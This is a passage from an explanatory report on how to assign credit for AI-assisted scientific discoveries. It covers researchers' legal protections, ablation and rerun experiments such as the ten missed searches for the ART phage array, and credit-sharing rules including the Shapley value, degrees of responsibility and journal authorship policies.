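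In Mestre's case, an auditor could start by checking the settings on his and his colleagues' accounts. In 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats from users who allowed it. Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on "any user transcripts" may still be accurate for the model that ran the search, but would be easier to assess if the company said which model versions and accounts the statement covers.

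### What protects a researcher

A researcher who types unpublished work into a commercial model has less legal protection than many scientists probably assume. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, Audrey Im, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, reviewed the main protections under US law and found gaps in all of them.

The terms of service are the first thing to check, but the company writes them, and they may let it keep what users type for internal use. Some courts treat privacy policies as notices rather than contracts that users can enforce. The Federal Trade Commission could still treat a misleading privacy promise as a deceptive practice and might penalize the company, but that wouldn't give the researcher credit for the discovery. It is also unclear whether an AI company owes researchers a duty of loyalty, as a lawyer owes a client.

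Opting out of training helps if everyone on the project does it. Mestre's colleagues uploaded details too, so his setting could not have covered all of the group's work. An opt-out also doesn't remove what a model has already learned, and the company may still store the chats.

Trade secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Im warns that a court might treat typing the information into an AI product as giving up the secrecy. Even if the court didn't, the researcher would generally have to prove misappropriation, and the law doesn't stop anyone from working out the same thing independently. The case would therefore depend on the training data and logs that the company holds.

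Copyright protects the sentences in Mestre's draft dissertation but not the finding that jumbo phages carry these arrays, so anyone may restate that finding in other words. Some courts have held that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, so copyright may not prevent training on the sentences either. Patents can protect some inventions in biology but usually not mathematical results, since the law generally excludes formulas and abstract ideas.

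Given these gaps, researchers should protect their credit before they use a model. Posting a preprint early establishes a public date, and anyone not ready to publish can establish one by posting a hash of the manuscript. A contract that forbids training on the text is better than a setting that turns training off, and running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computer keeps the text in the laboratory. Often the model doesn't need the decisive idea. Mestre's group uploaded some details during administrative tasks that the model could perhaps have done without those details.

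The chemist could also plant a harmless false detail, such as an invented sample number, in the drafts she shares, and remove it before publication. If a later model produced that number with search switched off, she would have strong evidence that it came from her drafts.

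## Removing one contributor and running the work again

The chemist's log can't show whether her requirement about moist air led the model to the winning formula. To find out, she can send the same model the same prompt without the requirement and see whether the formula still appears.

This is the but-for test of whether the result would have occurred without a given contribution. An ablation repeats the work with one contribution removed or changed, while a rerun repeats it with nothing changed. The chemist needs reruns too, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may give a different list each time. A single list made without her requirement may lack the formula just by chance.

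Suppose she sends each version of the prompt twenty times. The formula appears in nine of the twenty lists made with her requirement and one of the twenty made without it. If the requirement made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The model could have found the formula without her, but her requirement seems to have raised the chance from about 5% to about 45%.

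### What to remove and what to keep the same

Five changes cover most of the disputes about AI discoveries.

| Change | What the comparison isolates | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the human hints | Advice that people gave during the work | Model, tools, opening prompt, budget and number of turns |
| Replace the expert prompt with the bare problem | Expertise that people put in before the run | The exact question, the data and the test for success |
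| Swap the model for a weaker one, or for plain search | What the stronger model adds | Scaffold, prompt and either the money or the number of attempts |
| Remove web access | What the system gets from documents it fetches | Local files and tools |
| Give people the task without AI | What the AI adds to the team | Skill, time and instruments, and nobody may have seen the result |

Each change can remove more or less than intended. Deleting a hint also deletes a turn in which the model would have done more work, so the experimenter should replace the hint with a neutral message such as "continue". Removing web access blocks retrieval but leaves everything the model learned in training.

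A weaker model is often cheaper, so it can make more attempts for the same money. It may do much worse than a stronger model when both get ten attempts, but just as well when both get a hundred dollars. Either comparison is reasonable, as long as the claimant says which one they used.

Removing contributions one at a time can also give the wrong answer. If the chemist's prompt and an attached paper both mention moist air, deleting either one may change nothing, although deleting both would lose the formula. If the work needs both a hint and a tool, removing either one makes the work fail, so each seems to deserve all the credit. It helps to test the pair together as well as separately. Dividing the value between them requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

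### Ten searches that missed the array

The best real example is ART, the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found in jumbo phages. Anthropic repeated the search ten times, and the agents missed the array every time. Because these reruns didn't remove any contributor, they show how reliable the search was but not which contribution mattered.

Ten runs can all fail even when the chance of success is above zero. If each run independently has a chance p of finding the array, the chance that all ten miss is (1 − p)¹⁰.

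| Chance of finding ART in one run | Chance that ten runs all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Setting (1 − p)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If the true chance were any higher, ten misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The reruns are compatible with a search that finds ART one time in five and with one that finds it one time in a thousand. Thirty misses would lower the bound to about 10%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%.

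Counting the original run as well would bias the estimated success rate upward, to one in eleven, or 9%. Anthropic would have had no reason to rerun this search if that run had failed. Suppose a hundred laboratories each run a search with a 1% chance of success. On average, one succeeds and announces its discovery, while the other ninety-nine announce nothing. The successful laboratory then does ten reruns, which will probably all fail, so it reports one success in eleven, about nine times the true rate.

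The first run also determined what counted as success. Nobody could have specified "finds ART" beforehand, so the 26% bound applies to finding ART, not to finding something new. A rerun that missed ART might have found a different system that was just as interesting. The original run would belong in the sample if Anthropic had fixed the number of runs and the definition of success before starting, and then reported every run.

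### Finding the array and recognising it

When Anthropic gave its models the relevant DNA, the four most capable ones noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. To find the array in a search, an agent must first reach the right stretch of DNA and then see what is odd about it, so its chance of success is the chance of reaching that stretch multiplied by the chance of recognising the array once there.

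If agents recognise the array 90% of the time and find it in at most 26% of searches, they reach the right DNA in at most about 29% of searches. Reaching the DNA is then the harder step. But one model recognised the repeats only 32% of the time when it had to open the DNA from files with analysis tools. At that rate, agents could reach the right files in up to 81% of searches and still find the array in no more than 26%. The ten misses alone therefore can't show which step failed, but the logs of the reruns would show whether any agent opened the right stretch of DNA without recognising the array.

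The path the agents took seems to have affected the result, judging by the logs of the successful run. smartmania.cz's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, which is close to the condition in which the models did best. The Irish Times reports that the agents also wrote their own software to explore the databases, so two searches given the same instructions could soon diverge.

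This affects the credit as well as the statistics. Several models can reliably spot the repeats, but one agent's decision to look there may have been lucky. A person who makes a lucky choice and understands its importance still gets credit for the discovery. But the ten misses matter more for judging what the system can do again.

The brief is the obvious contributor to remove next. According to smartmania.cz, it didn't mention repeats, but it included an instruction to look for undescribed partner genes right beside the enzymes, which is close to where the array turned out to be. A fair test would compare runs using this brief with runs using one whose only instruction was to find new reverse transcriptase systems.

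That test would need many runs. If the original brief finds ART 10% of the time and the shorter one 1% of the time, it would take about 100 searches with each brief to show the difference reliably. Constantin reports that the first search used 215.6 million tokens, so 200 searches would use about 43 billion. Another option is to restart from the log just before the supervising agent made its choice, and count how often it chooses the same stretch of DNA. This would use fewer tokens, but it would measure only that decision, because the agents had already done much of the work by then.

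Another useful comparison is with conventional search software. Yoon and colleagues argue that such software sorts genes by features that people choose in advance, so it misses other anomalies. An ordinary repeat-finding program might well find the ART array, but people now know to look for repeats. A fair baseline would use only features that a biologist would have chosen before September. A CRISPR detector might qualify, but its settings would matter, because the gaps between repeats are about 30 letters in CRISPR and 120 to 220 in ART.

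### What published comparisons have found

Tools can make a large difference. Luebbert describes a test in which several AI research agents had to retrieve sequence data from NCBI Virus, a virology database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When her team gave them *gget virus*, a conventional program that always returns the same answer to the same request, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. If a discovery depended on such data, the people who wrote that program would deserve credit. But the agents only had to retrieve existing data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to making discoveries.

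Studies of evolutionary search, the method AlphaEvolve uses, have reached different conclusions about how much its complexity improves results. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time, including the evolutionary process, the background information in the prompt and the larger of the language models. On two mathematical tasks, the system did worse without each of them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared such systems with much simpler ways of sampling programs from a language model. The simple methods matched or beat the complex ones in all three areas it covered, including the search for better mathematical bounds.

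The two findings are compatible. Engineers tune the parts of a system to work together, so removing one may hurt performance more than never having included it. Comparing a complicated system with a good simple one is therefore a better test of whether the complexity was necessary than removing parts. *Simple Baselines* also found that performance on the mathematical bounds depended mainly on the search space and the knowledge in the prompt, which experts had supplied. This supports giving much of the credit to whoever set up the problem.

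Measuring how much the choice of model matters requires keeping the problems and the marking the same. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of models on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Most leading models scored under 10%. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three solutions that settled an open question or improved on the best published result. HorizonMath excludes types of problem that standard algorithms can solve, so plain search is less likely to explain these results than it would be elsewhere.

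Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that people can already approximate. Too many digits of that number would be an unintended hint, because a model could adjust a formula until it matched them. The prompts therefore give at most five significant figures, while the checker compares up to 20 decimal digits.

There is less evidence on human hints, and much of it consists of single cases. In one, from OpenAI's collection of early science experiments with GPT-5, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked the model for the symmetries of an equation that describes fields around a black hole, and it failed. He then gave it the simpler flat-space version as a warm-up. The model solved that, and then solved the original. The warm-up looks like an important human contribution, but the model might have succeeded on a second attempt without it. Running twenty fresh sessions with the warm-up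 and twenty without would have shown more clearly whether the warm-up helped.

The choice of task can matter as much as the change being tested. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports runs in which the share of designs that attached ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the target. Comparing one model on easy targets with another on hard ones would therefore reflect differences between the targets more than differences between the models.

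The best-known trial of people working without AI is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed on some and not on others. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are now far out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current systems. But the mistaken belief is a good reason not to rely on scientists' own estimates of how much AI helped them.

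### Models that have forgotten, or never knew

Training is the hardest contribution to remove, because nobody can delete a paper from a finished model the way they can delete a sentence from a prompt. Machine unlearning tries to approximate deletion by adjusting the model's internal numbers until the model no longer produces the chosen information, while keeping as much of its other ability as possible.

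*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using removal to test whether a model can make discoveries. Researchers would make the model forget a known theorem and everything that gives it away, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and statements from which it follows in a few steps. They would then ask the model to derive the theorem from the axioms and tools it still had. Success would suggest that the model can reach the result without remembering it.

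Deciding how much to remove is difficult. The derivation is too easy if a lemma that almost states the theorem remains, but if researchers remove every useful lemma, the model may fail only because they have damaged its mathematical ability. Unlearning can also hide information without erasing it, and a little further training has often recovered supposedly forgotten facts. Careful researchers would therefore check that the model can still solve unrelated problems of similar difficulty, and would try hard to make it recall the missing theorem before testing whether it can derive it.

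Training a new model only on text from before a chosen date avoids this difficulty. Demis Hassabis has suggested giving a model only what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Historians and economists have begun to build models of this kind, though for other purposes. Ranke-4B, a family of models from a group led by researchers in Zurich, has versions with training cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

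These models have far less text to learn from than modern ones. Ranke-4B was trained on 80 billion tokens, fewer than the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents produced in their work on Navier–Stokes. If such a model fails to find general relativity, it may be too weak. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later knowledge had reached the model. An old book with a modern preface in the training data could spoil the test, as could a prompt from somebody who knows which facts Einstein found important.

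### Knowing that a problem has been solved

Announcing a result affects every later attempt at it, even by people who never read the proof. For example, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, in May 2026. Days later, Anthropic reported a disproof by a Claude model.

Even if the Claude model never had access to OpenAI's proof, Anthropic's staff knew that an AI system could solve the problem, which made an attempt worth paying for. They also knew that the conjecture was false, although most mathematicians had believed it. If they asked the model for a counterexample, it did not have to decide whether to try to prove or disprove the conjecture. That decision probably held back many mathematicians, who would have spent their time looking for a proof.

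In a hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of finding the disproof if it spends its whole budget looking for one. Without a hint, it follows the usual opinion that the conjecture is true and looks for a disproof in only one run out of ten, so its overall chance is 1%. Telling it that the conjecture is false raises this to 10%, even though nobody has given it any mathematics.

Anthropic's result is therefore reasonable evidence that more than one company's model could produce such a disproof in the days after the announcement. But the but-for test is about whether Anthropic would have had one in May if OpenAI had announced nothing, and the result is only weak evidence of that. The same applies to Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI started work after a rumour, because anyone who repeats that work now has a much stronger hint than the rumour.

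An experimenter could measure the effect by using a model whose training ended before May 2026, with no web access, and varying how much it is told:

1. The bare question, asking whether the conjecture is true or false
2. The same question, with the news that somebody has settled it
3. The news that it is false
4. The news that the counterexample uses algebraic number theory

A large jump between the first two versions would mean that encouragement alone helps. If most of the gain came with the fourth version, the mathematical idea would matter more than knowing the answer. It would also help to mix the conjecture with problems that are still open, and to have someone who doesn't know which problems have been solved run the sessions and decide when to stop them.

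### Old models, human memories and large bills

The model needed to repeat the work may no longer be available. Wang and colleagues identify the model that worked on Knuth's problem of the three tours as Claude Opus 4.6. Later models may have read Knuth's published solution in training, so a clean rerun needs that version or another of similar age. Companies regularly withdraw old models, but Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Researchers could therefore repeat old work, but only with Anthropic's help. A group that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy.

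Rerunning the work is harder when the contributor removed is a person, because the chemist can't forget the formula and start again. The experimenter needs other people of similar skill who haven't heard of the result, and in a small field there may be none. It is better to randomise at the start, by choosing at random which of a laboratory's open problems people may use AI on. Becker and colleagues did this with tasks in their programming trial. Even this is becoming difficult, though. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, later had to rethink its design because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, and the tasks that remained were not typical of their work.

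Repeating the work can also be too expensive. At several million dollars each, twenty repetitions of the Navier–Stokes effort could cost as much as a large research institute spends in a year, and nobody will spend that to settle an argument about credit. When runs are this expensive, it makes more sense to repeat one decision from a saved point in the log, or to run the whole system on a smaller problem. Neither would show how often the full run would succeed, and a hint that matters on a small problem may be useless on a large one.

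### A design that a small group could afford

Knuth's problem would make a good first experiment, because a computer can check the answer quickly and the published accounts disagree about whether Filip Stappers gave Claude his thirteen solved cases. An experiment can show how much difference those cases would have made, though not whether he provided them.

1. Write down the comparison and the test for success before starting. Here the comparison is between prompts with and without the thirteen cases. A run succeeds if its rules produce three complete tours for every odd m from 3 to 99.
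2. Choose a model whose training ended before Knuth's solution appeared, and record its exact version. Switch off web access and any memory of earlier sessions.
3. Try a few runs to see whether the task is suitable. If the model always succeeds or always fails, removing the examples will reveal nothing. These trial runs don't count towards the result.
4. Do 20 runs with the examples and 20 without, in random order, so that a silent change to the model affects both groups.
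5. Give every run the same limit on tokens and the same reminders, written beforehand. Nobody may add advice halfway through.
6. Let a program score the answers, and publish all 40 logs, including those of runs that crashed.

If each of the forty runs used a million tokens at an average price of $10 per million, the experiment would cost $400. Forty runs would usually be enough to detect a contribution that raises the success rate from 5% to 45%, but probably not one that raises it to only 15%. A group that can't find a suitable old model could use a problem from HorizonMath, which publishes its problems and checking programs. Some of the problems involve improving a known bound, so the group can compare how far each run gets. When successes are rare, this usually reveals more than counting them.

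Suppose 12 of the 20 runs succeed with the solved cases and only one succeeds without them. If Stappers turned out to have supplied the cases, he would deserve substantial credit for the construction. If the figures were 12 and 11, there would be little reason to change the usual account that Claude found it.

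## Turning contributions into shares of credit

An ablation can show that a contribution mattered, but people often want a number, such as 40% for the chemist and 60% for the AI. Several rules produce such numbers, and their results can differ even when nobody disputes the facts.

For her next project, the chemist wants an electrolyte that works in freezing weather. Suppose we have rerun the search many times, with and without each contributor, and know the chance of finding one within a month. "AI alone" means that someone gives the model the goal and contributes nothing else.

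| Who works on it | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| The chemist alone | 5% |
| The AI alone | 10% |
| Both | 60% |

The chemist and the AI work together and find the compound. How much of the credit should the AI get?

### Why but-for losses don't add up

Without the chemist, the chance of success falls from 60% to 10%, so the but-for test credits her with 50 points. Without the AI, it falls to 5%, so the AI gets 55. The total is 105 points, but there are only 60 to share. The test credits each party with the part of the chance that requires both, so it counts that part twice.

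Scaling both figures down until they add to 60 would fix the total here, but not in the opposite case. If either party would certainly have found the compound alone, removing just one of them changes nothing, so the test gives both zero credit for a discovery they made.

King proposes giving an AI system substantive credit when it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof and the central interpretation, and the discovery would probably not have happened without it. In the original example, the AI and the chemist both meet the last requirement, a but-for condition. If either would have succeeded alone, the AI fails this condition even if it did all the work. The condition can help show that a contribution mattered, but not how large a share of credit it deserves.

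### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids both problems. Contributors join one at a time, and each is credited with the value they add when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible joining order.

| Order | Chemist adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist joins first | 5 | 55 |
| AI joins first | 50 | 10 |
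| Average | 27.5 | 32.5 |

The averages add to 60, so the AI gets 54% of the credit and the chemist 46%. If each would certainly have succeeded alone, whoever joined first would add 100 points and the other nothing, so each would average 50 points and get half the credit.

For any number of contributors n, the value for contributor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

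Here v(S) is what the group S achieves, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every group without i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second bracket is how much i adds to what S achieves.

The chemist's 5 points and the AI's 10 make only 15. The other 45, called the interaction term, arise only when the two work together. *shapiq* (2024), which presents software for such calculations, describes a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The Shapley value splits the 45 points equally, which gives the chemist 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 points and the AI 10 + 22.5 = 32.5.

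The reruns provide no evidence for an equal split, so three-quarters of the credit in this example comes from the rule rather than the evidence. If neither party could have achieved anything alone, the rule would give each exactly half, whether the chemist supplied a brilliant idea or just a database password that no one else had.

The AI's share also depends on who uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes an AI's value alone from the value it adds for a particular person. The added value is larger exactly when the person and the AI together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. This is true here, since the AI adds 55 points for the chemist but scores only 10 alone. An expert who already had the AI's information would gain little from the same output.

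### Degree of responsibility

Another approach measures how close a contribution came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a contributor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the result to depend on that contributor. Contributors who did not cause the result get 0.

They illustrate this with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter is decisive and gets 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter gets 1/6.

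If the chemist and the AI would each have succeeded alone, removing the AI is the only change needed to make the result depend on the chemist, and vice versa, so each gets 1/2. If the discovery needed both, each gets 1. These figures are not shares, because they need not add to 1. In the 11–0 election, they add to 11/6.

The freezing-weather example involves chances, so responsibility has to be averaged over the possibilities, much as in Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame". Suppose that the pair succeeds whenever either party would have succeeded alone, and that the two would never both have succeeded separately. Out of every 60 joint successes, 45 needed both parties, the AI could have managed 10 alone and the chemist 5. The AI was decisive in 55 of the 60 and the chemist in 50, so their average degrees of responsibility are 0.92 and 0.83. These are the but-for losses divided by 60,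 but they don't have to add up to 1.

Responsibility also depends on timing. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows for the possibility that Billy's accurate throw missed. In the same way, if the AI finds a compound on Monday that the chemist would have found alone on Friday, she has no responsibility for that discovery. The Shapley value would split the credit equally, because it ignores who made the discovery first.

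People's judgments seem to follow this approach more closely than the but-for test. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, who asked people to judge the responsibility of individuals in groups that played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the answers better than a simple counterfactual model. These results don't show that people assign responsibility fairly.

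### Who counts as one contributor?

Suppose a chemist, her student and an AI make a discovery that needed all three of them. The Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. If we count the chemist and the student as one contributor, the AI's share rises to half, even though nobody's work has changed.

The difference comes from the rule. The Shapley value lacks a property, listed in *shapiq*, that would require a merged pair to get the sum of its members' values. The Banzhaf value, a related rule, has this property, but it gives the three parties a quarter of the credit each and leaves the last quarter unassigned.

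With large numbers of agents, the effect is enormous. Suppose one person is indispensable and works with 950 agents.

| How the agents contribute | Person's share | All agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent would be enough | 950/951, or 99.9% | 1/951, or 0.1% |
| Every agent is indispensable | 1/951, or 0.1% | 950/951, or 99.9% |
| All 950 count as one AI system | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the person completes a working team unless she joins before all the agents, which happens in one in every 951 orders. In the second row, whoever joins last completes the team, and everyone is equally likely to be last.

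The first two rows describe different facts, since an agent that others could replace really is less important. But the third row could describe either case. A company could therefore change its AI's share by reporting one system instead of 950 agents. One remedy is to divide the credit between the people and the AI first, then within each group. Whoever divides the credit still has to justify starting with those two groups, and should do so before seeing the shares.

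### Do Shapley's conditions suit science?

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a set of four conditions, or axioms. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) examines these axioms as they apply to intellectual work.

| Axiom | What it requires | How well it suits scientific credit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole value | It suits money better than praise, because praising one person takes nothing from another |
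| Nullity | Anyone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing | It rules out honorary authors, but also ignores a student who tested failed candidates, unless ruling them out counts as value |
| Symmetry | Contributors who add the same to every group get the same | It suits evidence about what mattered, but ignores effort, skill and risk |
| Additivity | Credit for two results together equals the credit for each, added up | It can count one idea several times |

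Doron-Arad and Mossel consider additivity the hardest to defend, because results can depend on each other. For example, additivity would credit the argument behind the solutions to Erdős problems 728, 729 and 401 three times if each solution were valued as a separate result.

They also prove that fair shares can encourage worse work. Suppose the chemist can choose between the AI's formula for a compound worth 100 points, to which she would add nothing, and her own formula for one worth 5. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, nullity and additivity would give her no credit for the better compound and all 5 points for the worse one, so she would get more credit by choosing the worse one. Replacing additivity with a weaker condition that Doron-Arad and Mossel propose doesn't remove this incentive.

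Dropping the condition altogether does. One such rule splits the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by some route, whether or not the creator took that route. Under this rule, the chemist would get 50 for using the AI's formula and 2.5 for using her own. But if she used her own, the AI would also get 2.5 for a compound it had nothing to do with. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this approach to citations and acknowledgements, which recognise earlier work without giving it a weight.

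### Calculating shares from records

*MaxShapley* (2025), a proposal for crediting the sources of AI-generated answers, notes that an exact Shapley value requires the result for every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors form 1,024 groups. If each of OpenAI's seven staff choices in the Navier–Stokes effort counted as a contributor, and the agents together counted as an eighth, there would be 256 groups to test. At several million dollars a run, testing each group once could cost about a billion dollars.

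Several projects therefore try to calculate shares from records of the work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that software read a provenance graph and divide the income from a discovery automatically. The data provider would get a licensing fee, the model's developer a payment for computing, and the human expert who set the agent's constraints the main reward. For rewards that arrive years later, the proposal suggests PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. The paper, which comes from Google DeepMind, concedes that calculating exact marginal contributions may not be practical, and it does not test the scheme. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand that the human expert deserves the main reward.

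*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) divides credit among AI agents. An agent gets credit for a hypothesis only if the records link it to producing, supporting or coordinating that hypothesis. Taking part in the same session isn't enough. The system reserves a set fraction of the credit for coordination, and a lead agent that publishes a hypothesis of unknown authorship gets only that fraction. The paper warns that links in the records don't prove sole authorship.

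In *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiate their shares of credit. They declare what they expect to contribute, and the system revises the shares after auditing their work. In a test run, eight agents produced a paper, 19 credit records and a trail of 589 events. The final shares differed from an equal split and determined the order of authors. Guo and colleagues did not measure a split between people and AI, or test whether the shares matched what each agent had contributed.

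A language model can also estimate shares from a finished paper. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) ask language models how much each section, paragraph and passage about earlier work contributes, because a Shapley calculation would need versions of the paper written without various combinations of its references, and those don't exist. If a section gets 40% of the paper's credit, one paragraph gets a quarter of that, and a passage about an earlier study gets half of the paragraph's credit, the earlier study receives 5%. They compared the models' estimates with human annotations of 50 papers. Agreement with the annotators shows that a model can imitate their judgments, but not that the earlier study was responsible for 5% of the paper's value. The method also divides credit between papers, not between people and AI.

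Bansal and Gangwani studied human–AI work, but their CreditMap sessions tested which roles a ledger could capture. No published test seems to compare automatically calculated shares for people and AI with what happens when one of them is removed.

### What numbers reveal and conceal

The best argument for numbers is that they expose assumptions. To support his 60/40 split with a table of success rates, Lenat would have had to decide whether "Eurisko alone" included the concepts and the starting fleet he had supplied. Two people who disagree about a share can also use such a table to find which figure they dispute.

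The AI's Shapley share depends heavily on how it would do alone, but that figure is often missing. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that studies usually compare people alone with people using AI. Such a study would show that the chemist's chance rises from 5% to 60%, but not how the AI would do without her.

| If the AI alone would succeed | AI's share of the credit |
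|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 46% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 55% | 92% |
| 60% | 96% |

The deadline matters just as much. Suppose that with ten years instead of a month, the chemist alone would succeed 80% of the time, the AI alone would still succeed 10% of the time, and the two together would succeed 90% of the time. The AI's share would fall from 54% to 11%, although its work on the actual discovery was the same.

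Even a complete set of figures can look more precise than it is. If each success rate came from 20 runs, with 1, 2 and 12 successes, the AI's share would again be 54%, but with a 95% range of roughly 40% to 68% from chance alone.

Anyone who knows the rule can manipulate the result. A company can raise its AI's share by testing the chemist alone under a tight deadline, and a chemist can raise her own by testing the AI with a poor prompt. Guo and colleagues list other risks, including false claims, collusion and fake identities. They add that conceptual framing, repair work and coordination are hard to measure, and that credit scores should support human judgment, not replace it.

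*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in information theory, favours describing roles in a paper over stating a percentage split. In its example, a person simplifies a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma, which the person then needs for the rest of the proof. A percentage would hide how each step made the next one possible.

### When to report a share, a range or a description

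Giving each contributor a single share makes sense when people have to divide something fixed, such as royalties. They should agree on the contributors, the measure of success and the deadline before the work starts. If they negotiate the percentages without measuring anything, they should call them an agreement, not an estimate of who caused the discovery. If they calculate the percentages from measured success rates, they should publish those rates too, so that readers can apply a different rule for dividing credit.

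A range is better when experiments can put bounds on the missing figure. Suppose the AI alone fails in all ten runs. Its true success rate is then probably below 26%, so if the other two rates are well established, the AI's share lies between about 46% and 68%. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) shows how to report such uncertainty. It calculates Shapley values for four differences between an AI network and human ones, using all 16 combinations, and gives a 95% range based on 10,000 resamples of the data. This was possible because a computer could change each difference separately. A range for credit should also cover reasonable disagreement about who counts as one contributor.

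Credit for most AI-assisted discoveries is best described in words, because nobody has measured how the people would have done alone or has the resources to repeat the work. Authors can name the contributions they consider decisive, including earlier work by other people, as *From Formulation to Articulation* suggests. The dialog report from *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* would help, because the turning points it lists include small choices by the model as well as decisions by people.

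For the chemist's original compound, a good description would be: "The AI produced the formula after the chemist required that the material survive moist air. The formula appeared in nine of twenty lists with that requirement and in one of twenty without it. The chemist chose it from forty candidates, and her student found the furnace schedule that worked."

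## Naming authors, inventors and discoverers

A description of who did what can include everyone who contributed to a discovery, but papers, patents and prizes each have their own rules about who can be named. For the chemist's compound, these rules would produce different lists of names.

### Authors

Many journals base their authorship rules on those of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* gives four criteria, and an author must meet all of them.

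| Criterion | The chemist | The student | The AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to the data | She set the requirements and chose the candidates | He made and measured the compound | It produced the formula |
| Drafting the paper or reviewing it critically | Yes | Yes, if he gets the chance | It could write a draft |
| Approving the final version | Yes | Yes, if he gets the chance | No |
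| Agreeing to be accountable for all of the work | Yes | Yes, if he is willing | No |

Anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to help with the draft and approve the final version, so the chemist can't keep the student off the paper by not showing him the draft.

The model arguably meets the first criterion and could help with the second, but it fails the last two. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that AI tools can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has taken the same position since the early months of ChatGPT. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

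Kaebnick et al. describe accountability as the usual argument against AI authors, and it is a good one. If the compound's conductivity turns out to be a measurement error, somebody has to withdraw the paper, and an AI co-author would give the people involved something to blame. But the argument doesn't show that the model contributed little. Journals also publish papers by authors who have died, and the surviving co-authors answer for the dead authors' work. So readers can reliably learn from an author list who is accountable, but much less about where the ideas came from.

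### What authors have to disclose

The rules therefore rely on disclosure to show what the AI did. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. ICMJE asks authors to say, in both the cover letter and the paper, which tool they used and what for. Within the paper, they should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI use for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. ICMJE warns that editors may in some circumstances treat nondisclosure as misconduct.

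None of these examples is a hypothesis, so the chemist would have to decide where to mention that the model produced the formula, although this is the AI contribution that matters most for credit.

The publisher Springer Nature covers this case more directly. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk:

- Green uses, such as polishing the language or stress-testing a research question, need no disclosure, though the publisher encourages it.
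- Amber uses, such as suggesting an experimental approach or finding patterns in data, require disclosure and human checking.
- Red uses include generating a hypothesis and presenting it as human-derived. The publisher doesn't permit them.

Under this policy, the chemist can use the model's formula as long as she doesn't pass it off as her own idea. But the green level has a weakness. Suppose she asks an AI to stress-test her plan for a new electrolyte, and it replies that she should require the material to survive moist air. The AI would then have supplied the requirement that made the winning formula much more likely, in a use that is on the green list. The policy also says that green uses shouldn't introduce new intellectual content, so a careful author would treat this use as amber, but one who looked only at the list of examples would treat it as green.

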